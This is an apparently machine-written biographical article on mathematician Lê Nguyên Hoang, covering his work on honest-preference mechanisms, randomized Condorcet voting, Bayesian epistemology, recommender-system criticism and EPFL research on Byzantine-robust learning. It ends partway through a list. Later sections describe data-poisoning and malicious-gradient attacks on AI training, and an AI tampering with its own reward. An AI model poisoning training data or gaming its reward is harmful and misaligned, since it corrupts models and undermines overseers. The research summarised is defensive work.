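# Lê Nguyên Hoang: mathematician, science communicator and co-founder of Tournesol

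## Mathematical training: designing rules that reward honest answers

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a French-speaking mathematician and science communicator who works on the security of artificial intelligence and on methods for large groups to make decisions together. He runs the YouTube channel Science4All and co-founded Tournesol, a platform for rating videos, and Calicarpa, a software security company. Much of his later work concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or other items each user sees, and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want or judge good. Before all of this, he spent several years studying an older mathematical problem, how to ask people what they want when some would gain by lying.

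Hoang's autobiographical page on the Science4All site and the Polytechnique Insights page about him, both titled *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, list his academic posts in the same order. The entry for Calicarpa is based on an online CV that DeepEnrich reproduces.

| When | Post or role |
|---|---|
| Before August 2010 | Engineering studies at École Polytechnique, near Paris |
| August 2010 to November 2014 | Doctorate in applied mathematics, Polytechnique Montréal |
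| From April 2012 | Founder of Science4All |
| 2015 | Postdoctoral associate, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| After MIT | Scientist and science communicator, EPFL, Lausanne |
| Later | Co-founder and president of Tournesol |
| Later | Co-founder and chief executive of Calicarpa |

### Why staff might lie about their schedules

Hoang's doctorate began as a problem in operations research, the mathematics of finding the best way to run a complicated system. An employer must have enough staff at every hour of the week, at the lowest possible cost. In the doctoral thesis, *Conception bayésienne de mécanismes et quantification de l'équité* (2014), Hoang set out to add employees' preferences to that calculation. François Soumis and Georges Zaccour supervised the thesis, and Kronos, a scheduling software company, helped pay for it.

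When people's stated preferences decide who gets what, they can have a reason to answer strategically instead of honestly. Hoang illustrates this with a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Charlotte adores chocolate, Valentine adores vanilla, and Gustave likes both. A program that maximizes their total satisfaction gives the chocolate to Charlotte and the vanilla to Valentine. Gustave, who answered honestly, gets nothing, and would have done better to claim that he loved chocolate even more than Charlotte does.

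Mechanism design is the study of rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce a good collective result. Hoang explained it to a lay audience on April 17, 2013, at Polytechnique Montréal's internal round of a contest in which doctoral students present their research in three minutes. His example was a scandal at the 2012 London Olympics, where officials disqualified eight badminton players for not trying their best in the preliminary phase. In his account, printed in Polytechnique Montréal's *Lê Nguyên Hoang to represent Polytechnique at Votre soutenance en 180 secondes* (2013), the players were saving their energy for the next phase. The tournament rules gave them an incentive to do so that clashed with Olympic values. The talk, "Favoriser l'honnêteté" (encouraging honesty), took first prize among thirteen contestants. Hoang writes in his thesis that he went on to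 take part in the interuniversity final.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. This is a demanding condition, and the thesis mostly uses a weaker one, which requires honesty to be each person's best choice provided that everybody else is honest. Hoang gives several reasons for wanting this. A rule that rewards lying penalizes honest people, which seems wrong in itself. Honest answers also let the organizer learn what people tend to want and design a better rule next time.

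Economists also have a general method, called the revelation principle, for turning a rule that rewards lying into one that rewards honesty. The designer starts with any rule and works out how self-interested people would lie under it. The designer then builds a new rule that takes each person's true preferences, applies the best lie on that person's behalf, and feeds the result into the old rule. People no longer gain by lying, because the new rule already includes their best lie. The drawback is that the designer must first compute the lies.

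### The return function

Computing the lies is hard because each person's best lie depends on everyone else's. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In a scheduling problem, players also have only probabilistic beliefs about one another's preferences. A strategy then has to specify an answer for every preference a player might have, which is very hard to represent on a computer when there are infinitely many possible preferences.

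Hoang got around this by tracking the consequences of actions instead of strategies. For a given player, the return function gives the probability distribution of what that player will receive from each possible action. People estimate this informally when they ask what might happen if they did something and how likely each outcome would be. Hoang compares it to learning a card game, where most players remember which plays have tended to work, but few reconstruct their opponents' full strategies.

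In each round of the computation, the program simulates many plays of the game, records what each announcement brought back, and uses that record to find the best announcement for each kind of player. The next round simulates the game with this new behavior. Hoang shows that an equilibrium in strategies corresponds to an equilibrium in return functions, so working with return functions loses nothing relevant. He also proves in the thesis that the rounds converge, assuming the return function can be approximated as closely as one likes. Hoang, Soumis and Zaccour later published the method in *The return function* (*European Journal of Operational Research*, 2019).

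Hoang applied the method to cake-cutting with up to 20 players. He took the rule that would be ideal if everyone were honest and computed how selfish players would respond. They understated their preferences, which is the opposite of Gustave's lie. For example, someone who loves chocolate and hates vanilla does best to claim only a slight preference for chocolate. Players with no strong tastes lost heavily as a result. The direction of the profitable lie therefore depends on the details of the rule, and guessing it is risky. By adjusting the ideal rule to anticipate this behavior and then applying the revelation principle, Hoang obtained rules that reward honesty, and he reports improvements of around 10 to 15 percent.

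### Measuring unfairness

A schedule can suit the staff on average but still be bad for some of them, so the thesis also needed a numerical measure of fairness. The older literature on cake-cutting had two main tests. A division is proportional if each of *n* people thinks their own share is worth at least 1/*n* of the cake, and envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share. Both are yes-or-no tests, but an optimization program needs a quantity to maximize or minimize.

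Adding up satisfaction scores poses a deeper difficulty, because the standard theory of utility fixes a person's scale only up to the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding one employee's score to another's is meaningless until both are on a common scale. The usual fix sets each person's worst conceivable outcome at 0 and best at 1, but Hoang found this hard to justify.

Hoang's alternative uses the other people's shares as the yardstick. Take one employee, and let *μ* be the average value that this employee would put on the colleagues' shifts, and *σ* the standard deviation of those values. The normalized satisfaction is

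(value of own shift − *μ*) / *σ*.

An employee who rates two colleagues' shifts at 4 and 8 has *μ* = 6 and *σ* = 2. If the same employee rates their own shift at 9, the score is 1.5, because they value it one and a half standard deviations above the average of their colleagues' shifts.

Hoang uses this score to build a measure of felt injustice. Each person has a potential to complain, which falls at a slowing rate as their score rises. If that potential exceeds the average among the people around them, the excess counts as their feeling of unfairness. The unfairness of the division is the average of these feelings over everyone. Hoang also includes a social network to represent who compares themselves with whom, reasoning that engineers pay more attention to what other engineers get than to what doctors get. Hoang, Soumis and Zaccour published this part of the thesis in the journal *Omega*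 in 2016, as *Measuring unfairness feeling in allocation problems*. PolyPublie, the university's repository, lists the other two thesis papers as technical reports.

The last of the four papers tested related ideas on real scheduling problems, with 29 employees, six kinds of work and a week divided into 15-minute periods. Only the employees' preferences were invented. The program first found the cheapest possible schedule, then looked for the one the staff would like most among those costing at most a small percentage more. In two test cases, replacing the worst-to-best scale with a socially normalized one narrowed the gaps between employees and raised the average score, from 1.88 to 2.10 in one case and from 1.87 to 2.24 in the other. Hoang judged both methods on the social scale described above, which is closely related to the new one, so the comparison probably favors the new method somewhat.

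This program had no protection against lying. Hoang openly acknowledges that it took employees at their word because there was no time left and the computations were too heavy. Describing a person's preferences took about twenty numbers in the scheduling problem, compared with two or three in the cake problems.

A small experiment suggests that the gap mattered. Hoang gave each of 20 volunteers a set of "real" preferences and asked them every day for two weeks which preferences they wished to announce. A scheduling program assigned the shifts each evening, and the volunteers earned points according to their real preferences. Nine virtual players always told the truth. After what Hoang describes as a hard apprenticeship, the volunteers found dishonest strategies that beat honesty, and the scores of the nine truthful players fell in the final rounds. Several of the volunteers were fellow students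 in optimization and game theory, so ordinary staff might take longer to find a lie that works, though they would have years to look.

### Elections decided by a lottery

Voting raises the same problem in a purer form, because voters choose a single winner and have nothing to divide. In October 2014, a month before the date on the thesis, the Montréal research center GERAD issued the report *The randomized Condorcet voting system*. It grew into *Strategy-proofness of the randomized Condorcet voting system* (Hoang, 2017), a paper in *Social Choice and Welfare* that lists Hoang's affiliation as MIT.

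The starting point is an idea of the Marquis de Condorcet, the 18th-century French mathematician. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each other option, one against one. Condorcet thought such an option should always win, and also showed that there may not be one. Suppose that voters rank three options as follows:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
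| 27% | x | y | z |
| 31% | z | x | y |
| 42% | y | z | x |

Then x beats y by 58 to 42, y beats z by 69 to 31, and z beats x by 73 to 27. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have had another one. (Hoang's manuscript prints the third ranking as y, x, z, evidently a slip, since x would then beat both rivals.)

The randomized Condorcet voting system looks for a winner among lotteries instead. A lottery gives each option a probability. Two lotteries can be compared by drawing one option from each and checking which option the majority prefers. The majority prefers the lottery that wins this comparison more often than it loses. Mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that some lottery is always at least as good as every other by this test, and that it is unique if no two options tie. A computer can find it quickly with linear programming.

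In the example, the lottery draws x, y and z with probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*. Against a guaranteed x, it wins when it draws z and loses when it draws y, so *r* must be at least *q*. Against a guaranteed y, it wins with x and loses with z, so *p* must be at least *r*. Against a guaranteed z, it wins with y and loses with x, so *q* must be at least *p*. All three conditions hold only if each option has a probability of 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors, where the only safe plan is to choose at random. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule elects it with certainty.

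The rule predates Hoang, who lists earlier authors who reached it independently, under names such as "maximal lottery" and "game-theory method". He contributes a proof that when a Condorcet winner exists, no set of voters who share the same ranking can gain by voting dishonestly together. He credits the mathematician Rémi Peyre with the sketch of this proof.

Let x be the Condorcet winner, and suppose some voters lie on their ballots. If they prefer an option y to x, their honest ballots already rank y above x, so lying can't give y any more help, and x still beats y. They can only make x lose to options they like less than x. After the lie, the lottery must still do at least as well as x by the majority test, so it draws options that beat x at least as often as options that x beats. The options that now beat x are all worse than x for the liars, and x still beats every option they prefer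 to it. They are therefore at least as likely to end up with something worse than x as with something better.

In this proof, Hoang assumes that a voter prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the better option of the two, regardless of how much better that option is. Under the usual assumption, that people weigh each outcome by how much they value it, a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1977 implies that the rule is not strategy-proof.

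The misprinted ballots also show how voters might benefit from lying. Suppose 42% of voters honestly rank y, x, z, so that x wins outright. If they all pretend to rank y, z, x, they create the cycle in the table, and the result becomes a three-way draw. Instead of a certain second choice, they get equal chances of their first, second and last. By Hoang's criterion they have gained nothing, because the draw is better for them a third of the time and worse a third of the time. But a voter who values y at 100, x at 10 and z at 0 goes from 10 to an average of about 37, and so has a reason to lie. If that voter valued x at 60, the same lie would lower the result from 60 to an average of about 53. Hoang expects real voters to be fairly cautious about risk, which would help the rule, but this is a guess about psychology that the theorem can't settle. The theorem also doesn't cover elections in which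 the honest ballots already form a cycle.

Hoang proves that the rule is the only one with this property among rules that depend only on which option wins each one-against-one contest. The Schulze method, a respected rule that also elects Condorcet winners, lacks it. In Hoang's example with 15 voters, y is the Condorcet winner, but seven voters who rank x, y, z can get x elected by moving y to the bottom of their ballots.

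Hoang proves that no rule that always elects Condorcet winners can stop every group of voters with different rankings from gaining by a coordinated lie. The proof uses only four options and seven voters. It considers one set of ballots that could have come from four different sets of true preferences, each with its own Condorcet winner, if one or two voters lied. To remove the incentive to lie in three of these cases, the rule must give three of the options a probability of 1/3 each and the fourth option none. In the remaining case, the fourth option would win if everyone voted honestly, but by lying together, two voters with different rankings each get a two-thirds chance of an option they prefer to it.

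In one special case, when the options lie on a line from left to right and voters' preferences follow that line, the randomized rule also resists coordinated lying. Earlier rules achieved this only if officials placed every candidate on the line and rejected ballots that didn't fit it. Hoang's result needs neither step. The paper ends by strongly recommending the rule for practical use.

### The same lottery in AI alignment

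In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues from Google DeepMind, the London School of Economics and the University of Waterloo proposed a close variant of this rule for training chatbots. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to fit a score to each answer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that this amounts to counting how many comparisons each answer wins, which can override a majority. Suppose two people out of five rank the answers red, green, blue and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The model learns to answer red, although three of the five people put blue first.

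They tested the alternative on copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between colors. The standard method did settle on red, and it switched to blue when green was no longer an option. The method based on maximal lotteries chose blue both times. When the preferences formed a cycle, it chose each color about a third of the time, while the standard method settled on one arbitrarily.

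Unlike Hoang's rule, the variant takes the size of each majority into account. In the example with 27, 31 and 42 percent, it would choose x with probability 38%, y with 46% and z with 16%, whereas Hoang's rule gives each a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work by Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn and do not cite Hoang, so this is a parallel development and not evidence of his influence. They also have a different aim, which is to make the model respect majorities, and their simulated raters all report their preferences truthfully. The experiments therefore do not test whether real raters could steer a chatbot by lying, which is the question Hoang's theorems would bear on.

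## Science4All, science communication at EPFL, and the books

Hoang began explaining mathematics to the public while still a doctoral student. In April 2012 he launched Science4All, a website where he hoped researchers and enthusiasts would publish articles for lay readers. Hoang recalls that many friends promised to write, but few did, and fewer still took the time to write well. He wrote articles himself to keep the site going and ended up loving it. According to the site's home page, he wrote most of the articles, on subjects from fractals and string theory to glaciers and the regulation of electricity markets.

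The site was drawing about 400 visits a day when Hoang began moving toward video. He made a series on general relativity and, in 2014, a documentary about mathematics in the *classes préparatoires*, the intensive courses that prepare French students for the entrance exams of the *grandes écoles*. Science4All has an English YouTube channel, but the French one is more popular. AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL, put its audience at over 165,000 subscribers in 2020, and Hoang's page at Polytechnique Insights later put it at over 220,000. Some later videos cover YouTube's algorithms, AI ethics and the manipulation of information. Waag's *Science4All*, an entry in a Dutch institute's guide to learning about algorithms, describes them as more technically ambitious than most French-language material on AI.

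### Channels and podcasts at EPFL

Hoang worked as a science communicator at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, from 2016. There he managed two more YouTube channels, both started by Rachid Guerraoui, a computer science professor who also became his research collaborator. Wandida offers short lessons for bachelor's students and has more than 500 videos and 3 million views, according to Academia Europaea's *Rachid Guerraoui*. ZettaBytes, started in November 2016, has more than 140 videos, many of them interviews with researchers. Academia Europaea describes these as presenting open problems to graduate students, but an undated copy of the ZettaBytes page describes the channel as offering big ideas for a general audience. The page lists about 8,800 subscribers, a small fraction of the Science4All audience.

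Hoang's French-language podcasts include Axiome, with the philosopher Thibaut Giraud, and Probablement. A third podcast, Robustly Beneficial, grew out of a group that met regularly at EPFL to discuss AI ethics. Hoang made it with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another research collaborator, and Louis Faucon. The group's Robustly Beneficial Wiki, written mainly by the same three, suggests research directions to people in more than a dozen occupations, including economists, doctors and journalists.

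### The books

Hoang has published four books in French, one of which has also appeared in English.

| Book | Co-author | Publisher and date | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *La formule du savoir* | None | EDP Sciences, June 2018 | 402 |
| *The Equation of Knowledge* (English edition of the above) | None | Chapman and Hall/CRC, 2020 | 460 |
| *Le fabuleux chantier* | El Mahdi El Mhamdi | EDP Sciences, 2019 | 296 |
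| *Turing à la plage* | Rachid Guerraoui | Dunod, June 2020 | 208 |
| *La dictature des algorithmes* | Jean-Lou Fourquet | Tallandier, March 2024 | 368 |

### Bayes' rule

The first book is about a formula for changing one's mind. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after some data D have come in:

P(T given D) = P(D given T) × P(T) / [P(D given T) × P(T) + sum of P(D given A) × P(A) over all rival theories A]

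P(T) is the prior, the probability of the theory before seeing the data. P(D given T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true.

Suppose 1% of people have a medical condition. A test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of the people who don't have it. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, 891 test positive too. Only 90 of the 981 positive results are correct, so someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the condition. A second positive result would raise this to about 50%, if the test's errors are independent.

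In an outline also titled *The Equation of Knowledge*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong, Hoang compares theories to gamblers who bet on what the data will be. A theory gains credence when it gives the observed data a higher probability than its rivals do. In the medical example, only the ratio of 90% to 9% matters. A poorer test, with a detection rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 2%, would also lead to a 9% chance. A theory can therefore gain credence from data that were improbable under it, as long as they were even more improbable under the alternatives.

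One of the book's examples is the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two infant sons. The prosecution's expert stressed how rarely two infants in one family die of natural causes. That probability means little until it is compared with the probability that a mother murders two infants, which is also extremely low.

### Bayesianism as a theory of all knowledge

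In *La formule du savoir* (2018), according to its description, Hoang argues that Bayesianism is the right philosophy of knowledge, in opposition to the usual accounts of the scientific method. This goes further than accepting the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, which few people dispute. One of the usual accounts is the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should propose theories that observation could refute. Another is the standard statistical test, which rejects a hypothesis if the data would be too unlikely under it. Both allow a scientist to judge a theory on its own, which is impossible under Bayes' rule because a theory's credence depends on its rivals. Hoang also wants people to ask how credible a theory is instead of whether it is true.

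He sees theories mostly as tools for predicting data, so he considers it pointless to argue about whether their components, such as electrons, are real. In ethics, he favors judging actions by their consequences, weighted by probability, with special attention to catastrophes whose probability is small but not negligible.

The purest version of the idea comes from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Bayes' rule requires every theory to assign a probability to any possible data. Solomonoff also required that a computer be able to calculate these probabilities, which makes every theory a kind of computer program. An ideal reasoner would start with all such programs, give the shorter ones higher prior probabilities, and update on everything it observed.

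Hoang acknowledges that no brain or machine could do this, and the third part of the book is about approximations. Some algorithms, for instance, sample the possible theories by moving from one to the next. They give good answers if they run long enough, but if they stop early, the result depends heavily on where they started. Hoang suggests that brains probably work in a similar way, which might explain some of our cognitive biases.

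### Where do the priors come from?

A standard objection to Bayesianism is that the answer depends on a starting probability, or prior, that doesn't come from the data. In the medical example, the prior came from a known rate of 1%. Nobody has a comparable figure for whether a new theory in physics is true or whether a politician is lying. Two people with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, which seems to make knowledge subjective.

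Hoang replies that nobody can do without priors, so it is better to be open about them. He titled a chapter of the French edition "Gloire aux préjugés" ("Glory to prejudices"). He relies partly on a theorem that, under mild assumptions, only Bayesian methods are "admissible". A statistical method is inadmissible if another does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in some cases. Someone who refuses to choose a prior therefore either behaves as if they had chosen one or uses a method that they could improve without doing worse in any case.

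He also points to confounding variables, hidden factors that can distort a comparison. A hospital that takes the most severe cases may have a higher overall death rate than its neighbor, even if it does better with both mild and severe patients. To compare them fairly, an analyst has to suspect that severity matters. Hoang counts this kind of judgment about plausible explanations as a prior, and argues that data analysis requires it.

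These arguments make a good case that everyone relies on priors, but they are less helpful for choosing them. If one person puts the chance of the medical condition at 0.1% before the test and another puts it at 10%, a single positive result takes them to about 1% and 53%. Four independent positive results would bring them to about 91% and 99.9%, so enough evidence largely settles the matter, but many real disputes never get that much. Solomonoff's preference for short programs narrows the choice, but a program's length depends on the programming language, which someone also has to choose.

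### How readers received it

David Aldous (2020), a retired Berkeley probabilist, reviewed the English edition for the Mathematical Association of America. He liked its lively style, "rather like you are listening to an inspiring lecturer". But he found the treatment of each subject "rather superficial" because the 22 chapters cover so many, and he thought many of the connections to Bayes were strained. He also saw little relation between the book and what working statisticians do. Aldous would not give it to a beginner, but he would recommend it to the occasional student who asks about the philosophy of science.

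The publisher's page for *The Equation of Knowledge* includes the compliments from this review but omits the criticisms. Several other endorsements there come from people close to Hoang: Georges Zaccour supervised his thesis, Rémi Peyre sketched the voting proof, and El Mhamdi was his co-author. Stan Lipovetsky's favorable review in the journal *Technometrics* looks more independent. Aldous may have underrated the book's effect on newcomers. One reader on LessWrong credited the French edition with prompting a master's degree in machine learning, and thought it had changed their way of thinking more than a textbook would have.

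In the same LessWrong discussion, Hoang said he had not yet found time to study how far honest Bayesians can agree if a few malicious people have infiltrated the group.

### Making AI "robustly beneficial"

*Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), the second book, also discusses malicious people. Hoang wrote it with El Mhamdi, who had recently completed a doctorate in Guerraoui's laboratory. Its full title translates roughly as "the fabulous endeavor to make artificial intelligence robustly beneficial". "Robustly" means that the benefits should survive bad data, attacks and unforeseen side effects.

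Before publication, El Mhamdi and Hoang posted a detailed outline on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. They argue first that making AI beneficial is urgent, and second that it is a huge challenge. They conclude that people with all sorts of talents, including lawyers and psychologists, should get the best possible conditions to help.

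The argument for urgency mostly concerns software that already existed in 2019. YouTube's 2 billion users watched for half an hour a day on average, and 70% of views came from the site's recommendations. Hoang and El Mhamdi link such systems to addiction, polarization and anger. They argue that AI already kills, as a side effect of maximizing attention, and cite the spread of anti-vaccination messages and of hostility to minorities in Myanmar. The strength of this claim depends on how much of the harm would have happened anyway, since vaccine refusal and ethnic violence are much older than YouTube.

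They also put the probability of human-level AI by 2025 at at least 1%, which they thought was enough to justify serious worry, but said the case for urgency doesn't depend on this estimate. El Mhamdi made the same point in EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, saying that people worry about an AI that nobody can switch off, but millions already can't turn off their smartphones.

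The second part of the argument includes the difficulty of switching a system off. Stopping YouTube's recommender, for example, would mean persuading much of the company's board. An emergency switch could make things worse, because a hacker or a blackmailed engineer might use it. Hoang and El Mhamdi conclude that AI has to be safe despite humans. They also doubt that anyone can slow AI down much, given the money and political power at stake and the good it could do in fields such as health care. This limits the safety measures one can realistically demand, since competing companies will reject any that cost too much.

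Choosing the system's goal is harder still. Many powerful systems learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and a slightly wrong reward can lead to very bad behavior. In his thesis, Hoang had looked for rules that make people report their preferences honestly. In the book, he and El Mhamdi argue that honest reports would not be enough, because people's stated preferences are biased and inconsistent. Someone may want to keep watching videos at 2 a.m. and also wish that they didn't want to. Hoang and El Mhamdi call the second wish a volition, and would rather have AI serve volitions. They acknowledge that there was little research on how to identify volitions. They still see a role for voting, as a way to reach agreement in a limited time.

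A capable system might also tamper with its own reward, much as a person can take drugs to feel good without achieving anything. Hoang and El Mhamdi think the solution is to design rewards that give the system a reason to protect the mechanism that issues them. They call this perhaps the most critical and most neglected problem of all. It is close to the problem in Hoang's thesis, where an employee might game the schedule.

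Readers of the forum objected most to the working title, "AI kills", which the authors admitted was clickbait. One commenter expected it to make the debate more confused and political, and Hoang and El Mhamdi dropped it. Another warned that calling an AI race inevitable could help bring one about. A third complained that the outline ignored the good AI had done and treated AI too much like a person, arguing that it is only a function that makes predictions. Hoang agreed that talking about AI as if it were a person has bad side effects, but defended it as a useful way to anticipate what reward-seeking systems will do.

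EPFL announced an English edition for 2020. Some time after June of that year, Hoang's website still described the translation as "hopefully forthcoming".

### Two later books

*Turing à la plage* ("Turing at the beach") is a short introduction to AI based on the ideas of the British mathematician Alan Turing. Hoang and Guerraoui start with what an algorithm is and what no algorithm can do, then move on to learning machines. Turing argued in 1950 that harder tasks would need programs too complicated for people to write, so machines would have to learn. The book also covers the Turing test, creativity, and AI's malicious uses and side effects.

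Nathalie Revol (2021), a researcher at the French computer science institute Inria, reviewed it warmly in the bulletin of the Société informatique de France, praising its clarity and choice of examples. Her one reservation was that the authors sometimes stretch results from computer science to cover everyday life. They quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, anyone able to appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. Revol found this perhaps a little excessive. The mathematical question concerns solutions that a computer can check quickly by a fixed procedure, and nobody has such a procedure for recognizing a great symphony.

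*La dictature des algorithmes* (Hoang and Fourquet, 2024) returns to the recommender systems discussed in *Le fabuleux chantier* (Hoang and El Mhamdi, 2019), with more emphasis on who controls them. Hoang and Fourquet argue that multinational companies and authoritarian states run these systems for profit or power, and that this harms mental health, human rights and democracy. In the subtitle, they claim that a democratic digital transition is possible. Their main demand is for algorithms under democratic control, whereas the 2019 book mainly called for more research and talent.

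Hoang has since contributed to a collection of critical essays on AI, which the French graduate school EUR ArTeC launched in Paris in January 2026.

### Why good videos are not enough

*Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), an article in *Frontiers in Communication*, is the most direct link between Hoang's work as a communicator and his later projects. Hoang argues in it that good science videos are no longer scarce, at least on widely covered subjects such as vaccination and climate change. He contends that the main obstacle is getting people to see them, and that YouTube's recommender has more influence over that than anyone.

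He cites YouTube videos as evidence that good material exists and can be popular. A 3Blue1Brown video presenting the proof of a hard mathematical result had more than 7 million views, and a VSauce video on the Banach–Tarski paradox had over 29 million. Most science channels, however, remain small.

Hoang measures the recommender's power with a figure from YouTube's chief product officer, that 70% of views come from recommendations. He estimates that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their audience would grow by about 70%. Of every 100 views, the 70 that come from recommendations would become 140, while the other 30 would stay the same. This assumes that people would click on the additional recommendations as readily as on the existing ones, and Hoang warns that indirect effects could make the growth larger or smaller.

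In a survey he cites, 88% of viewers of a selection of German science channels were male, most were between 13 and 24, and around 85% were already interested in the natural sciences. If science videos mainly attract people who like science, recommending them more to everyone else may bring in fewer viewers than the estimate implies.

The article's main example is a video that Hoang helped make. On March 14, 2020, 39 French science YouTubers released a joint appeal for people to keep their distance and stay at home. It received about half a million views across at least 28 channels. Hoang estimates that it may have saved around 10 lives, and that 10 million views might have saved hundreds. He assumes that 80% of the viewers were already being careful and that the video persuaded half of the rest, or about 50,000 people. He then assumes that being careful cuts the number of people each patient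 infects from 2 to 0.8, and projects the epidemic forward eight weeks.

Hoang advises taking these numbers with "a huge grain of salt", because small changes in the assumptions greatly alter the result. The model also includes no data on whether anyone changed their behavior, and it counts each view as a different person, although people who follow several of the channels may have watched more than once. The example shows how much a video's reach could matter, but it is weak evidence of the actual effect.

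YouTube was already removing misinformation, including a reported 200,000 videos with harmful medical claims. Hoang doubts that removal is the best approach, since critics call it censorship and it may strengthen conspiracy theories. He prefers another application of mechanism design, which a Facebook manager described in 2019. Facebook had noticed that users were posting content just short of what it would remove, because such content spread so well. It began to recommend content less the closer it came to breaking the rules, which took away the incentive to post it.

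Hoang wants platforms to go further and actively promote the best material. He thinks the bigger danger may be that trivial content crowds out important news, which deleting falsehoods does not prevent. He expects companies to resist, because promoting the best material would conflict with their interest in keeping people watching, and he thinks social pressure and probably regulation will be necessary.

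Someone would also have to decide which videos are best, and Hoang admits that even science communicators disagree about this. Accuracy is only one consideration. A video in favor of eating local food may be correct but matter less for the environment than one about eating less meat. Research on physics videos had found that clear and correct explanations can leave viewers with their misconceptions intact, and more confident than before. Hoang concludes that people will probably never fully agree on what is important, and that some form of voting is needed. His solution was Tournesol, then in development, which would ask experts to compare videos two at a time.

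## Research at EPFL on learning from untrustworthy data

On LessWrong, Hoang had set aside the question of what a group can still learn if a few of its members are malicious. Researchers in Rachid Guerraoui's Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL were already studying a version of the question in which the members are computers.

Hoang seems to have come to this research through the videos. Guerraoui writes on his web page, *Prof. Rachid GUERRAOUI*, that he started ZettaBytes with Hoang and Wandida with El Mahdi El Mhamdi. In *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, Hoang (2018) divided alignment into five jobs, from collecting data to choosing actions, and warned that many people would have a reason to corrupt the data of an influential AI system. The 2020 revision cites the laboratory's papers as part of the answer to this problem, along with a draft that Hoang wrote with El Mhamdi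 and Sébastien Rouault, another of Guerraoui's doctoral students. Hoang's later co-authors at EPFL included Sadegh Farhadkhani and Oscar Villemaud.

Hoang's job title also changed. A later biography puts research on the security of AI algorithms ahead of science communication. Télécom Paris, where he has been an assistant professor since 2026, describes the EPFL post as postdoctoral research.

### Why averaging fails

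Developers often split the training of an AI model among many machines. A central server sends them the current model, and each uses its own data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the model and repeats the process. A Byzantine participant is one that may send arbitrary or malicious data. It could be a hacked or broken machine, or a fake account on a social network.

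If four honest workers report 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a Byzantine one reports 1,000, the average is 201.6, although the honest workers' average is 2. The median, or middle value, is 2, and would still be 2 if the Byzantine worker reported a million.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Julien Stainer (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the weakness affects any weighted average that gives every worker some weight. If a server uses such an average, a single Byzantine worker who knows the other reports can force the result to any value. Hoang did not work on this paper.

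The paper also proposed a rule for gradients, which contain many numbers and so have no obvious middle value. The rule is called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. With *n* workers, of whom up to *f* are Byzantine, it adds up the squared distances from each report to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbors and selects the report with the lowest total. In the example, each report has two such neighbors. The two reports of 2 score 1 each, the reports of 1 and 3 score 2 each, and the report of 1,000 scores almost two million. Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if *n* is greater than 2*f* + 2 and the honest gradients are not too noisy. They assumed that all honest workers draw their data from the same source, so that honest reports differ only by chance.

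### When honest people disagree

That assumption is reasonable for a company's own machines but much less so for the users of a social network. Suppose five people rate how acceptable a comment is, and their ratings are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. If all five are honest, the average is 4, but the median is 0, and the two tens have no effect on it. If one rating is fake, the average of the honest ratings is 2.5 when the fake is a 10 and 5 when it is a 0. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so any rule for combining them is off by at least 1.25 in one of them.

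Malicious gradients are harder to spot in large models. Two honest gradients that differ by only 0.01 in each of a trillion parameters are 10,000 apart in straight-line distance. A malicious gradient could therefore differ from an honest one by 10,000 in a single parameter and still be no farther from it than the two honest gradients are from each other.

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied learning without a trusted server, where messages can arrive late and honest participants have different data. Hoang was one of the six authors, who are listed alphabetically. They proved that learning under these conditions is equivalent to a simpler task, in which honest participants must settle on nearly identical lists of numbers close to the average of their starting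 lists. This is possible only if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine. Even then, the error that no method can rule out grows in proportion to the differences between honest participants.

The protection slows training. In tests on image-recognition networks, the lighter of their two methods slowed it by up to 1.7 times when the participants' data were alike, and by more when the data differed. The other method, which tolerates more Byzantine participants, slowed it more than tenfold.

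### False gradients and false data

Critics objected that this research assumed an unrealistic attacker. Machines that belong to trusted companies rarely send invented gradients. A more plausible threat is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by adding misleading examples to its training data, which the machines then process correctly. An attacker who can only supply data seems to have much less power than one who can send any gradient.

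Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, showed that this is not always so. Hoang and Villemaud were the other two authors. They considered systems that learn a personal model for each user, as an autocompletion or recommendation tool might, along with a global model that everybody influences. Their theorem needs two main assumptions:

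- Each user's error function is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, so that training cannot get stuck in the wrong valley.
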